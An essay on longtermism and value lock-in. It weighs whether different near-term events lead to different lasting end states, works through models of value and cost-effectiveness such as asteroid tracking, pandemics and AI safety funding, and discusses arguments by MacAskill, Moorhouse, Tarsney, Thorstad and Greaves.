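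The figure is his judgement rather than the output of a model. Someone could accept every mechanism he describes and still think one in twenty was more reasonable, because the mechanisms explain how values could last but not how likely that is.

A fall in variance doesn't necessarily give anyone an opportunity to do good. If the variance of the future's value falls by a third by 2100, someone who knows what happened by then will expect the future to be better or worse than we expect today. But people today may not be able to tell which events will make it better. Long lives might keep tyrants in power, or they might give people time to learn from their mistakes and become wiser than anyone has ever been. MacAskill's definition of persistent path-dependence requires predictable effects on value, but most of his essay is about whether effects would last, and predictability is the least developed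 part of his case.

### When AGI might arrive

The claim that much of this could happen in our lifetimes depends on AGI. In 2025 MacAskill cited forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions, of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, on one definition. In his summary of the essay, he estimated an over one-in-three chance that AI will begin to accelerate its own progress explosively within ten years.

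The Metaculus figures imply a 13% chance that AGI arrives between 2045 and 2100, and a 10% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. A late arrival would weaken the estimate of a third less than it might seem, because that estimate covers the whole century. It would seriously weaken the estimate only if AGI came so late that little of the century remained.

What happens after AGI matters more, and the Metaculus figures don't cover it. MacAskill thinks an explosion of technology and industry is more likely than not. If it doesn't happen, long lives, redesigned minds and settlements around other stars could still be centuries away, even if AGI arrived within ten years.

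## Whether different beginnings lead to different end states

If every path led to the same values in the end, nobody would have a lasting influence, even if all the mechanisms MacAskill describes worked. As in the worked model, lasting influence requires at least two reachable end states, and near-term events must affect which one the world enters.

At the start of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list five claims that someone might make about the next millions or trillions of years:

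- Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- Darwinian pressure will spread intelligent life through the stars and quickly shape it to reproduce as much as possible.
- Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent beings to pursue some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- At no point will anyone be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years.
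- People can stabilise many features of society for millions of years, in many different shapes, and early events decide which.

Someone who expects extinction, reproductive competition or moral agreement thinks the end state is basically settled already. Finnveden and colleagues argue that many stable outcomes are possible, but they do not claim that one of them will happen. They think endless unpredictability is unlikely, and accept that one could reasonably argue that extinction, competition or moral agreement is probable. For example, most people might reach fairly similar ideas of the good if they thought for long enough.

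The best argument for near-certain extinction is that small risks accumulate. At a constant risk of 0.1% per century, humanity's chance of lasting a million years is about one in 22,000. An even chance would require an average risk below 0.007% per century. If extinction is nearly certain, every path ends in the same place, and people today can change only how long humanity lasts and how well it lives until then. Whether the risk can fall low enough to avoid this is the question of existential security. The other claims are about what happens if it does.

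### When competition chooses

Human behaviour does not look like the end state of natural selection. Bostrom (2009) points out that our instincts about having and raising children don't maximise the number of our descendants, and that fertility has fallen dramatically in rich countries. Evolution needs many generations to reshape behaviour, so today's low fertility may be temporary. If one person in a million belonged to a group that grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, the group would be as large as the rest of humanity in about 1,400 years, provided that its children stayed in the group and there was room for them. If that group failed, a million years would leave plenty of time for a similar one to appear.

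In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. He wants to undermine the belief that evolution tends towards worthwhile forms of life, and he says we have no strong reason for or against assuming that such an outcome is the default. If it is, he thinks humanity could escape it only by controlling its own evolution, which would require a singleton (a single world decision-maker).

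In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* mixes up control and competition, two processes that might stop values from changing. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the second, nobody takes over, and competition between many evolving groups makes the fittest values the most common.

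The distinction between takeover and competition matters more here than Hanson's use of it suggests. A takeover preserves the winner's values, so a winner with different values would produce a different end state. Competition would favour the fittest values no matter who held them at the start, so promoting other values today would at most delay the result.

MacAskill wants humanity to have time to reflect before any values become permanent, and he suggests limits on competition, such as international norms that stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson's main worry is that a central power able to enforce such limits could itself fix values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a regulator than under competition. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", the need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in, but Hanson thinks he underestimates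 the danger.

The same objection applies to Bostrom's singleton, which would replace one inevitable end state with several possible ones, depending on who ran it. That would create an opportunity for influence, but some of the new end states might be worse than the one the singleton was meant to prevent.

Carl Shulman had already questioned whether competition would eliminate good values. His 2012 blog post *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* imagines two advanced civilisations that begin expanding into an empty universe from nearby places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into homes for many people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and produce much less welfare, or even misery. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive because they could also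 expand at close to the maximum speed.

The Eudaimonians would have to expand at very nearly the same speed as the Locusts to reach much of the galaxy first. Suppose the civilisations start 100 light years apart, both expand in straight lines at constant speeds, and the Eudaimonians are 1% slower. The region they reach first is then a ball with a radius of about 5,000 light years, a small part of the Milky Way, and the Locusts reach everything else first. But caring about happiness gives the Eudaimonians no reason to build slower probes, and MacAskill expects probes to be cheap, so they could launch the same probes as the Locusts and promote happiness in the systems behind the frontier.

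Finnveden and colleagues mention a general version of this idea. If AI systems are equally good at practical tasks whatever their ultimate goals, the tendency for some values to outcompete others mostly disappears. They think the world's values might then stabilise even without deliberate effort, if people had also reached technological maturity, stopped ageing and learned to give AI systems any goal cheaply and reliably.

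Shulman's argument holds only if the Eudaimonians keep their values as they spread. If the values of new settlements could drift a little, some settlements would come to spend less on happiness and more on expansion, and selection would favour them. So the reply to Bostrom depends on the methods for preserving goals that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. Where those methods work, competition no longer leads to a single end state. If the Eudaimonians and the Locusts each took half of the accessible universe, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it. The shares would depend on who started first and how much each started with.

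Competition might still favour some values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the possibility that patient people will come to dominate, because those who care as much about later years as about this one save more and may have more children. This would narrow the range of outcomes without reducing it to one, because people can be patient for different reasons, such as expecting to live a long time themselves or serving a mistaken ideology. And if the major decisions come soon, patient people won't have time to become dominant.

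### Whether reflection would lead everyone to the same place

If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, careful thinkers with very different starting points might discover the same ones. People who disagree about religion or politics already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Many of their moral disputes are about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the status of women have changed in the same direction in much of the world, and advanced AI could help people correct their factual errors and bad reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected even a global dictator to work out what was good and pursue it.

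They examine "WAM-convergence" (widespread, accurate and motivational), in which most people with power arrive at the correct view of what makes the future good and care enough to act on it. Accuracy matters for whether the future is good, but early events would make just as little difference if everyone converged on the same mistaken view.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this convergence is likely, partly because people now agree mostly about things that are useful for almost any purpose. Good health, for example, helps both people who value pleasure and people who value achievement. With much more power over their circumstances, the first group might choose an undifferentiated state of bliss, which the second might regard as a waste of a life. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart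 after a hundred miles.

Past moral change does not reassure them either. The trend towards modern values might be an accident of who industrialised first and who won the Second World War, though people who hold those values naturally see it as progress. It might reflect what makes an industrial economy successful, which could change once human labour has no economic value. Or it might come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a revelation and the United States government was pressing for the change. Some past progress also came from mistreated groups that organised and protested. Chickens can't do that, and designers could make digital minds unwilling to.

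The strongest part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is about motivation. Suppose moral facts exist and turn out to be strange or very demanding. If believing that something is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it, people who like their present aims could choose not to learn the truth. If belief has no such effect, they could learn the truth and ignore it. Great wealth might make it cheap to do good, since even the most selfish person runs out of ways to spend on themselves. But MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that billionaires, who hold about $16 trillion, could expect roughly $800 billion a year from a 5% return and give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that return.

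If there are no moral facts, nothing outside people's own preferences would make their views converge. Even if two people both came to believe that only pleasure and suffering matter, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why two people reflecting separately would settle every such detail the same way.

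Whether there are moral facts doesn't settle whether people's values will converge, however. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an online essay, treats convergence as an empirical question. Someone who denies that there are moral facts can expect all humans to reach the same ideals after enough reflection, and someone who accepts them can expect permanent disagreement. The argument about pleasure makes convergence on one exact optimum look unlikely, but societies that disagreed only about the last details could still be very similar. Whether such differences matter depends on how quickly value falls with distance from the optimum.

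Even if reflection reliably led people from different beginnings to the same end state, lasting influence would still be possible if something could prevent that convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several possible obstacles: extinction, a future shaped by evolutionary forces that nobody chose, false ideas that spread too easily and discourage doubt, and early decisions that later people cannot reverse. There would then be at least two kinds of end state, depending on whether reflection succeeds or something cuts it short. In that case, promoting particular values would have little lasting effect, but protecting people's freedom to keep thinking could have a large one.

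Trade could make early events less important even if people never agree on values. Suppose most people want a modest paradise, while a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the billions of other galaxies, and both would get almost everything they wanted. They might reach that bargain from many different starting balances of power. But if two groups both want as much space as they can get, for incompatible purposes, neither has much to offer the other, and their initial shares of power largely determine the outcome.

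Bargaining also makes extortion possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the harm from carrying out even a small fraction of such threats could cancel much of the value of the future.

### If nothing ever settles

The case for perpetual change rests on history. In about five thousand years of written records, no state, religion or moral code has survived unchanged, although many rulers wanted theirs to be permanent.

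Finnveden and colleagues argue that if the world has a fixed chance of settling each year, it will almost certainly settle eventually. But that is of little use to someone acting now, because the effect of their action may be wiped out before the world settles. Suppose the chance of settling is p per century, and the chance of an event that wipes out the effect is 1% per century. The chance that the effect lasts until the world settles is then p/(p + 1%).

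| Chance of settling per century | Chance of having settled within a million years | Chance that the effect of an action today lasts until then |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Practically 100% | 97% |
| 1% | Practically 100% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 63% | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 0.01% |

The last column gives the chance that the effect lasts until the world settles, however long that takes. The world is certain to settle eventually in every row, but today's action has a good chance of influencing how it settles only in the first two. The argument that the world will eventually enter a lasting state therefore supports Greaves and MacAskill's first condition, that lasting states exist, much more than their third, that the world may enter one soon.

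It also fails if the chance of settling falls fast enough. If that chance is 1% this century and then falls by a tenth of its value every century, the world has about a 90% chance of never settling. The chance might fall like this if people spread among the stars until nobody could impose anything on everyone else, although permanent disunity would itself be a lasting state.

Even if the world is certain to settle into a lasting state, it might reach the same one from any beginning. The best reason to expect several possible end states is that the outcome would depend so much on the preferences of whoever achieved stability. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an immortal dictator, whom evolutionary pressure could not affect and who might learn what was morally right and not care. It is hard to see why all possible dictators would create the same society.

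### How much the end states differ in value

If a thousand possible end states are all equally good, there is no opportunity for influence in steering the world towards one rather than another. If they fall into two groups, and the states within each group are equally good, only which group the world enters matters. Similarly, Bostrom thinks the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and he mentions the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time.

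*Beyond Existential Risk* states this suggestion precisely as a claim called Dichotomy. On this view, the difference that life originating with humanity makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very large, and nothing we do can produce an outcome in between. If that is right, people who want to improve the long-run future should follow Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", and maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

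A formula separates what Maxipok counts from what it leaves out. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the gain in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first part comes from preventing catastrophe and the second from improving futures without one. Forethought gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If K₀ is 1, the first part is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the government would lower expected value by 0.04, yet under Maxipok it should still be created. If Dichotomy were true, such a case could not arise, because K would hardly ever change.

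Forethought considers three defences of Dichotomy and finds them all weak. One is that reflection and other forces draw any decent society towards the best one, as a planet's gravity captures whatever comes close enough. The doubts about moral convergence apply directly to this defence.

Another defence of Maxipok is that value has a fairly low ceiling. Few people would give up a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy, free people live in peace with almost no suffering among humans or animals, for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. So perhaps that world is already close to the best possible. But misery does not seem to have a similar limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. With roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, the worst future would then be vastly further below zero than the best one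 is above it. Anyone who gave the worst future even a minuscule probability would have to conclude that humanity should die out, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

The remaining defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources might produce thousands of times more value than any other likely use, so futures without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this, but argues that Dichotomy would not follow even if it were true, because different groups might control different parts of space. If those who chose the best use held 30% of the resources, the future would be worth about 30% of the best possible one, and if they held 31%, it would be worth about 31%.

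### A narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) reject the idea that avoiding disaster normally leads to a near-best future. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly great" future as one with at least half that value. They argue that without a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best outcomes, only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great.

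One reason is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that one serious mistake removes most of the value. People might live wonderful lives in a society that mistreats digital minds, or settles one planet when it could have settled billions, or bans the most valuable experiences as unnatural. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a toy model in which value is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Their figures match a model with five factors, in which the average future is worth about 0.03 and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48, and about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that much.

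The result depends heavily on the five factors being independent. If a single cause, such as how wisely a society makes decisions, gave all five the same score, about 13% of futures would be mostly great by the same standard, a much larger share than under independence. Someone trying to bring about a great future could then concentrate on that cause instead of five separate problems.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also find that most ways of measuring value set a demanding standard for a mostly great future. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If the value of good things and the harm of bad things are capped separately, and the cap on good things is low, one star system's worth of misery in a universe full of happiness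 could keep the future from being mostly great. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the cap sets an easier standard, but it has odd results. If good and bad almost balanced across millions of galaxies, adding one happy solar system could take the whole future from worthless to mostly great.

A narrow enough target could produce Dichotomy, because if only the very best use of resources had any real value, nearly every other future would be worth close to zero. The two views differ in how far an ordinary future falls short of the best. Great futures are rare as long as ordinary uses of resources are less than half as good as the best. The remaining defence of Dichotomy works only if they are about a thousand times worse. A wide range of futures, worth 1%, 10% or 40% of the best, lies between those levels, and in that range the choice between one surviving civilisation and another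 matters.

A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best as barren, since our own world with all its pain removed might be worth no more than that.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it might be. He now thinks it is 5–10%. In the introduction to his *Better Futures* essays, he uses illustrative figures of an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best. On these figures, removing all risk to survival would add two percentage points to the expected value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72, or 36 times as much. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

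These figures measure room for improvement, and an average of 10% is compatible with very different sets of end states. Every surviving future might be worth exactly 10%, in which case early events could not affect quality unless they opened up a new possibility. One in ten might be nearly perfect and the rest nearly worthless, as Dichotomy implies, and then improving surviving futures would mean raising that one-in-ten chance. Or surviving futures might be spread evenly between 0 and 20%, in which case a future worth 5% and one worth 15% would differ by as much as the average surviving future would lose by going extinct.

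## How far anyone can steer which end state is reached

People can act on differences in value between end states only if they can influence which one the world enters. Steering towards a better end state requires a near-term event that decides the outcome, an action that changes the odds of that event, and knowledge of which state is better. Defence against asteroids comes closest to meeting all three conditions. An impact could end humanity, astronomers can find dangerous asteroids in advance, and most people think survival is better than extinction. Proposals to steer values or institutions usually fall short on at least one condition.

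### What $100 might achieve

Greaves and MacAskill estimate how far spending can change the odds, and compare the results with bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100. They convert a cut in extinction risk into lives by multiplying it by the expected number of future lives, for which they use three figures. The highest is 10^24, which they believe is the minimum for any reasonable estimate. The second, 10^18, gives a one-in-a-billion chance to settlement of the Solar System and no chance to digital minds or wider settlement. The lowest, 10^14, assumes ten billion people per century on Earth for 10,000 centuries.

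Greaves and MacAskill's most concrete example is the Spaceguard Survey, a NASA programme to track asteroids near the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and found over 90% of those at least a kilometre wide. They assume that the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that early warning would cut that chance by a twentieth because people could try to deflect the asteroid or prepare bunkers and food. On these assumptions, the survey reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10^-16 per $100. Finishing the search would do less per dollar, because the chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid will hit in the next 100 years is now only about one in 150 million, and finding the last few might cost $1.2 billion.

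For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill draw on a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose three methods give a risk of an extinction-level pandemic in the next 100 years of between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50. They use 1 in 22,000. They also adopt the paper's estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk by at least a hundredth. For AI safety, they estimate that spending $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points, assuming a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and a 1% chance that the money would prevent it.

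| Spending | Cut in risk per $100 | Lives per $100 at 10^24 future lives | At 10^18 | At 10^14 | Future lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey | 5 × 10^-16 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Finishing the asteroid search | 3 × 10^-19 | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Health systems | 2 × 10^-16 | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| AI safety | 10^-12 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10^10 |

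At the lowest total, finishing the asteroid search and strengthening health systems both do less good than bednets, though health systems come close. The original survey does twice as much good as bednets, but nobody can fund it again. Only AI safety beats bednets by a large margin.

The AI estimate also needs a much shorter future than the others to match the cost-effectiveness of bednets. It requires 25 billion future lives, or two and a half centuries at ten billion people per century. If its inputs are right, work on AI safety would be worth funding even if nobody could influence anything beyond the next few hundred years. At the lowest population figure, most of the case for steering depends on those inputs.

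#### Measured and assumed inputs

Few of the inputs are measurements. Charity evaluators have good evidence about the cost of saving a life with bednets, and NASA knows what its survey cost and how much of the sky it covered. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but the 1% chance that such an impact would kill everyone and the benefit of early warning are assumptions. Estimates of pandemic risk differ by a factor of 12,000, and the effect of better health systems on that risk is a judgement that its proponents consider cautious. Both AI inputs are judgements. Greaves and MacAskill point to surveys in which the median expert put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at about 5%, but admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much safety work would achieve. All the estimates rely on a number of future lives that nobody can measure.

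The largest figure in the table therefore has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that such numbers are arbitrary, but argue that the conclusion fails only if the inputs are unreasonable. With 10^14 future lives, a 0.001% risk from AI and a 0.001% chance that $1 billion would prevent it, AI safety would save only 0.001 lives per $100. At the same population, bednets would still be better with a less extreme 0.0015% risk and 0.015% chance of prevention. Even these probabilities are very low, and a sceptic would have to defend them against the surveys.

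#### The direction of the effect

The table's figures are also based on the assumption that the money helps on balance. AI safety research might make dangerous systems easier to build, and studying dangerous pathogens might lead to a leak. Suppose $1 billion has a 55% chance of lowering the AI risk by 0.001 points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then a tenth of the figure in the table, or ten lives per $100 at the lowest population, which is 400 times better than bednets. Bednets would do better only if the chance of lowering the risk were below about 50.01%.

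Someone who is even slightly more confident that the work helps than that it harms has a strong reason to fund it, but someone who cannot tell a 51% chance of helping from a 49% chance cannot tell whether funding it is an excellent or a terrible use of money. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems right for most projects designed specifically to make AI safer, but it is less obvious for broader aims, such as faster economic growth, where the arguments for good and bad long-run effects are about equally developed.

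Greaves and MacAskill consider someone in the Middle Ages trying to improve the far future. This person would probably not have thought of advancing science, and might have supported spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. Our own efforts may look as misguided to later generations. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can include "everything I haven't thought of" as a possibility in our calculations, and that it is still rational to act on the evidence we have. This defends the decision but does not make it likely to turn out well, since the medieval reformer may also have been rational, and it would have been a disaster if the reformer's efforts had permanently succeeded.

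### If the reachable states are equally good

In a 2019 draft of his paper, Tarsney describes "Neutral Attractors", a challenge to longtermism that his models do not address. Like the world government that swings between good and bad, a large interstellar civilisation might last for a very long time while its norms and institutions kept changing. Its expected value might then be close to zero, in which case preventing extinction would have a permanent effect that did not matter.

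Survival would be worthless only if good and bad periods balanced almost exactly. Suppose good periods are worth 10 units per century and bad ones −10. If the civilisation spends 51% of its time in good periods, it is worth 0.2 units per century on average, or 2% of what a permanently good one would be worth. In the most optimistic column of the table, 2% of the AI figure is still 20 billion lives per $100. But if the share is 49%, preventing extinction does harm on the same scale. The possibility that nobody knows whether the average is positive is therefore a bigger problem for longtermism than the possibility that the average is small.

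Ignorance can produce the same result even if the civilisation never wanders. Tarsney imagines someone who gives similar credence to a future in which vast numbers of digital minds flourish and to an equally large one in which they suffer. The two nearly cancel in expectation, even though the civilisation will settle permanently into one or the other. This problem is easier to solve, because people might learn which future is more likely or change the odds. If the civilisation does wander, no information about its starting point will help. People could then make a lasting improvement only by changing the range over which it wanders, for instance by permanently ruling out the worst periods. That would require lasting institutions, and whether those are possible is disputed.

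Tarsney guesses that the fading of effects over time is a more serious problem than the neutrality of the states, but calls this little more than a hunch. He advises aiming for states that are stable on both sides, which favours preventing existential catastrophes over institutional reforms that others can easily undo. Preventing extinction is the aim with the clearest lasting effect, but it does not by itself improve the civilisation that survives.

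### Whether a reachable state has to be among the best

People who discuss longtermism online sometimes object that the end states we can reach are unlikely to be very good. A civilisation could be arranged in countless ways, and if near-best futures are as rare as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, it would be a coincidence if we could already bring one about. The usual reply is that the state we aim for only has to be better than the alternative. If the world is about to settle into a state worth either 3 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, choosing 5 makes it two points better for as long as that state lasts.

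The reply works when the world is about to settle whatever we do, but sometimes we could leave matters unsettled instead. Suppose an unsettled world has a 20% chance of eventually reaching a state worth 40 and otherwise ends up at 3. Its expected value is 10.4, so helping it to settle at 5 would lose more than half of that. Anyone who proposes making a good constitution permanent has to compare it with the futures it would rule out, as well as with a bad constitution. Preventing extinction avoids this problem because survival leaves later generations free to choose among whatever states are still available.

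#### Comparing world powers

People comparing American with Chinese dominance also need to know which outcome is better. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that anyone who thinks AI rule would be worse than human rule should not dismiss this comparison as hopeless, but the answer depends on how each country's institutions would develop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dominant democracy has a 60% chance of remaining free and a dominant autocracy has a 20% chance of becoming free. The chance of a free world is then 40 percentage points higher if the democracy wins. If the democracy had only a 30% chance of remaining free, the difference would be 10 points.

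MacAskill himself thinks the lower figure is a real possibility. In his Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better*, he warns that even democracies could well become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human workers. Ten points would still matter enormously if the result lasted a billion years. But people on both sides tend to believe their own country would rule better, so feeling strongly about the answer is weak evidence for it.

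The essay's proposals mostly avoid this choice. They aim to stop any one country from dominating, for example by having several countries develop advanced AI together, or by having America's democratic allies expand their role in making computer chips. They assume only that one unchecked power would be worse than several that check each other. That assumption is more widely shared, though disputable, since dangerous technology would be harder to control in a divided world.

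### How many opportunities there are

Showing that one action can influence an end state does not show that many can. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that the United States Congress had good longtermist reasons to fund the Spaceguard Survey. He then asks how many other decisions are like this one, in that the best option's expected long-term benefits are larger than any option's short-term effects.

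Even his favourable example is fragile. He supposes that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth once in 6,000 centuries, that an impact without warning has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and that there will be at least 10^13 future lives. He concludes that the survey, at $70 million, cost about $7 per expected life at the low end. But multiplying his inputs gives about 1,700 expected lives, or $42,000 each, which is ten times the cost of saving a life with bednets. The $7 figure is only possible if the chance of an impact is left out. On his other assumptions, the survey beats bednets only if there will be more than about 10^14 future lives and warning would always prevent extinction.

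#### Why most actions may not qualify

Thorstad argues that for most actions, the chance of a long-term effect falls much faster than its size rises. If an action's possible effects followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than 50 would be less than one in a million, and astronomical effects would contribute almost nothing to the action's expected value.

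Thorstad's evidence comes from economists' studies of how long the effects of historical events last. Half a century after American bombing, the most heavily bombed parts of Japan and Vietnam did not differ significantly from other areas in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some effects seem to have lasted, such as lower social trust in the African regions that suffered most from the slave trade, but Thorstad notes that these findings are few and often disputed, and that most of the events behind them also had huge short-term effects.

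These studies are good evidence about ordinary events but less informative about actions that might decide an end state, because none of the events they cover could have ended humanity or fixed its values. Suppose an action's effects follow the bell curve except for a one-in-a-trillion chance that it decides whether 10^14 people will ever live. No study of past events could detect that chance, yet it amounts to 100 expected lives. So whether the chance of large effects falls quickly depends on whether the action has any connection to an end state, which is the question at issue.

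Thorstad also argues that good and bad long-term effects largely cancel. He calls this "washing out", meaning cancellation rather than fading with time. The Roman destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but it is still hard to say whether for better or worse. He suggests that we should start with no opinion about whether an action will help or harm the far future, and treat any forecast as a noisy signal. In his model, if the typical error in the forecast is ten times as large as the typical true effect, we should keep only about 1% of the forecast effect. This reduces the lowest AI figure to one life per $100, which is still 40 times as many as bednets save. If errors are 100 times as large as true effects, the figure falls to 0.01 lives per $100, which is fewer than bednets save.

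Nobody knows which ratio is right. Only a few studies have checked forecasts made 20 or 30 years ahead, with mixed results, and Thorstad knows of none that tested forecasts over centuries outside narrow areas of science. Predicting value is also harder than predicting a single quantity. Distributing bednets will foreseeably prevent deaths from malaria, but it also affects population, economic growth and government services.

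Thorstad's last point is that people can choose only options they know about. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness on certain days might improve the whole course of history, but nobody could identify those children, so the existence of this option gives no donor a better choice. He thinks that all these problems may be largely absent from the Spaceguard case, because astronomers can predict orbits and Congress had a specific proposal to consider. He argues that for each new case, longtermists have to show either that the problems are also largely absent or that the case succeeds despite them.

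#### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), who are more sympathetic to longtermism, agree that the argument usually covers less than people think. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, they distinguish two views. On the minimal view, certain people, such as philanthropists, policymakers and those choosing careers, should direct more resources to a few risks from technology. On the expansive view, many kinds of action greatly improve the far future, effects on the far future dominate nearly every decision, and both claims would still be true even if the world spent half its income on improving the far future. They consider the expansive view possible but much more speculative.

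Few other actions seem to be strong candidates for doing more good in the far future than bednets do now. Broader ways of reducing the same risks, such as improving forecasting or preventing wars between major powers, seem promising, although many already get a lot of attention. The case for faster economic growth is less convincing, because welfare on Earth will probably level off, and faster growth would only bring that point forward. Settling space sooner could make a permanent difference, since the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year.

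Greaves and Tarsney are very uncertain about improving values and institutions. They know of no mechanism that would make such improvements as clearly lasting as extinction. They also note that huge numbers of talented people have been trying to change values and institutions for thousands of years, in competing directions. An extra campaigner therefore adds little, and somebody else may be working just as hard to undo the result. This is compatible with MacAskill's claim that a few events may soon make values permanent, but anyone who wants to influence those events should expect others to be trying too.

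The number of decisions affected matters as much as the number of causes. A transport minister cannot spend the road budget on AI safety, and someone choosing breakfast has no option that would bring about a nuclear treaty. Greaves and Tarsney consider the reply that every choice has some influence on something that matters in the long run. For example, a nutritious breakfast makes a person more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, and growth has some effect on the far future. They find the argument suggestive but inconclusive. Even if it holds, we can't use the effect on growth to choose a breakfast unless we know whether growth makes the far future better or worse.

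They also show that the best share of world income to spend on reducing existential risk depends heavily on whether the benefits are large or astronomical. Suppose the world spends 0.001% of its income on this and each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. The best share is then under 1% if an extra dollar spent this way is ten times as valuable as a dollar given to the very poorest people, and about 71% if it is 10,000 times as valuable.

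The lowest AI figure is 4,000 times the bednet figure. With that ratio, the model gives a best share of about half of world income. But this assumes the pattern of diminishing returns holds while spending grows 50,000-fold, and Greaves and Tarsney say the case for such a pattern is far from conclusive. If good projects run out sooner, the AI estimate could be right about the next billion dollars and still justify only a modest budget.

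### Choosing a state, avoiding one, or leaving the choice open

Someone who accepts that a few real opportunities exist still has to decide what to aim for, and the main options differ in how much knowledge they require.

| Aim | Example | What people have to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring about a chosen end state | Making one set of values permanent | That this state is better than everything it rules out | The choice is a mistake that nobody can correct |
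| Avoid a bad end state | Preventing extinction or a world dictatorship | That this state is worse than what would replace it | The world enters the same state later |
| Keep the choice open | Research, saving, or a ban on irreversible steps | That people will choose better later | The world settles before anyone uses the extra time |

#### Choosing a state

The simple five-factor model in *No Easy Eutopia* seems to favour giving one wise decision-maker control over everything. The average future is worth about 0.03 when the factors are independent. When they always have the same value, it is worth one sixth, more than five times as much, although no single factor is better on average. One person who might get everything right could therefore be better than many people who each get some things right.

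MacAskill notices this implication in the Forethought essay and warns against acting on it. Other people will resist someone who tries to take a larger share of power. Those who succeed may not behave as nobly as they expected, and they may be wrong about who deserves trust. Since a mistake would be permanent, these are strong reasons for caution.

He would rather aim for a good way of reasoning about values than for particular values, because it is an easier target. People with a slightly mistaken method may discover the mistake and correct it, but people with slightly mistaken values will probably want to keep them. The same applies to AI systems if they come to advise governments or make decisions themselves.

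#### Avoiding a bad state

People who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that extinction or a sadistic dictatorship would be terrible, so avoiding a bad state requires less agreement and less foresight than choosing a good one. However, the world may still fall into the bad state later, as with the treaty that lapses after a century.

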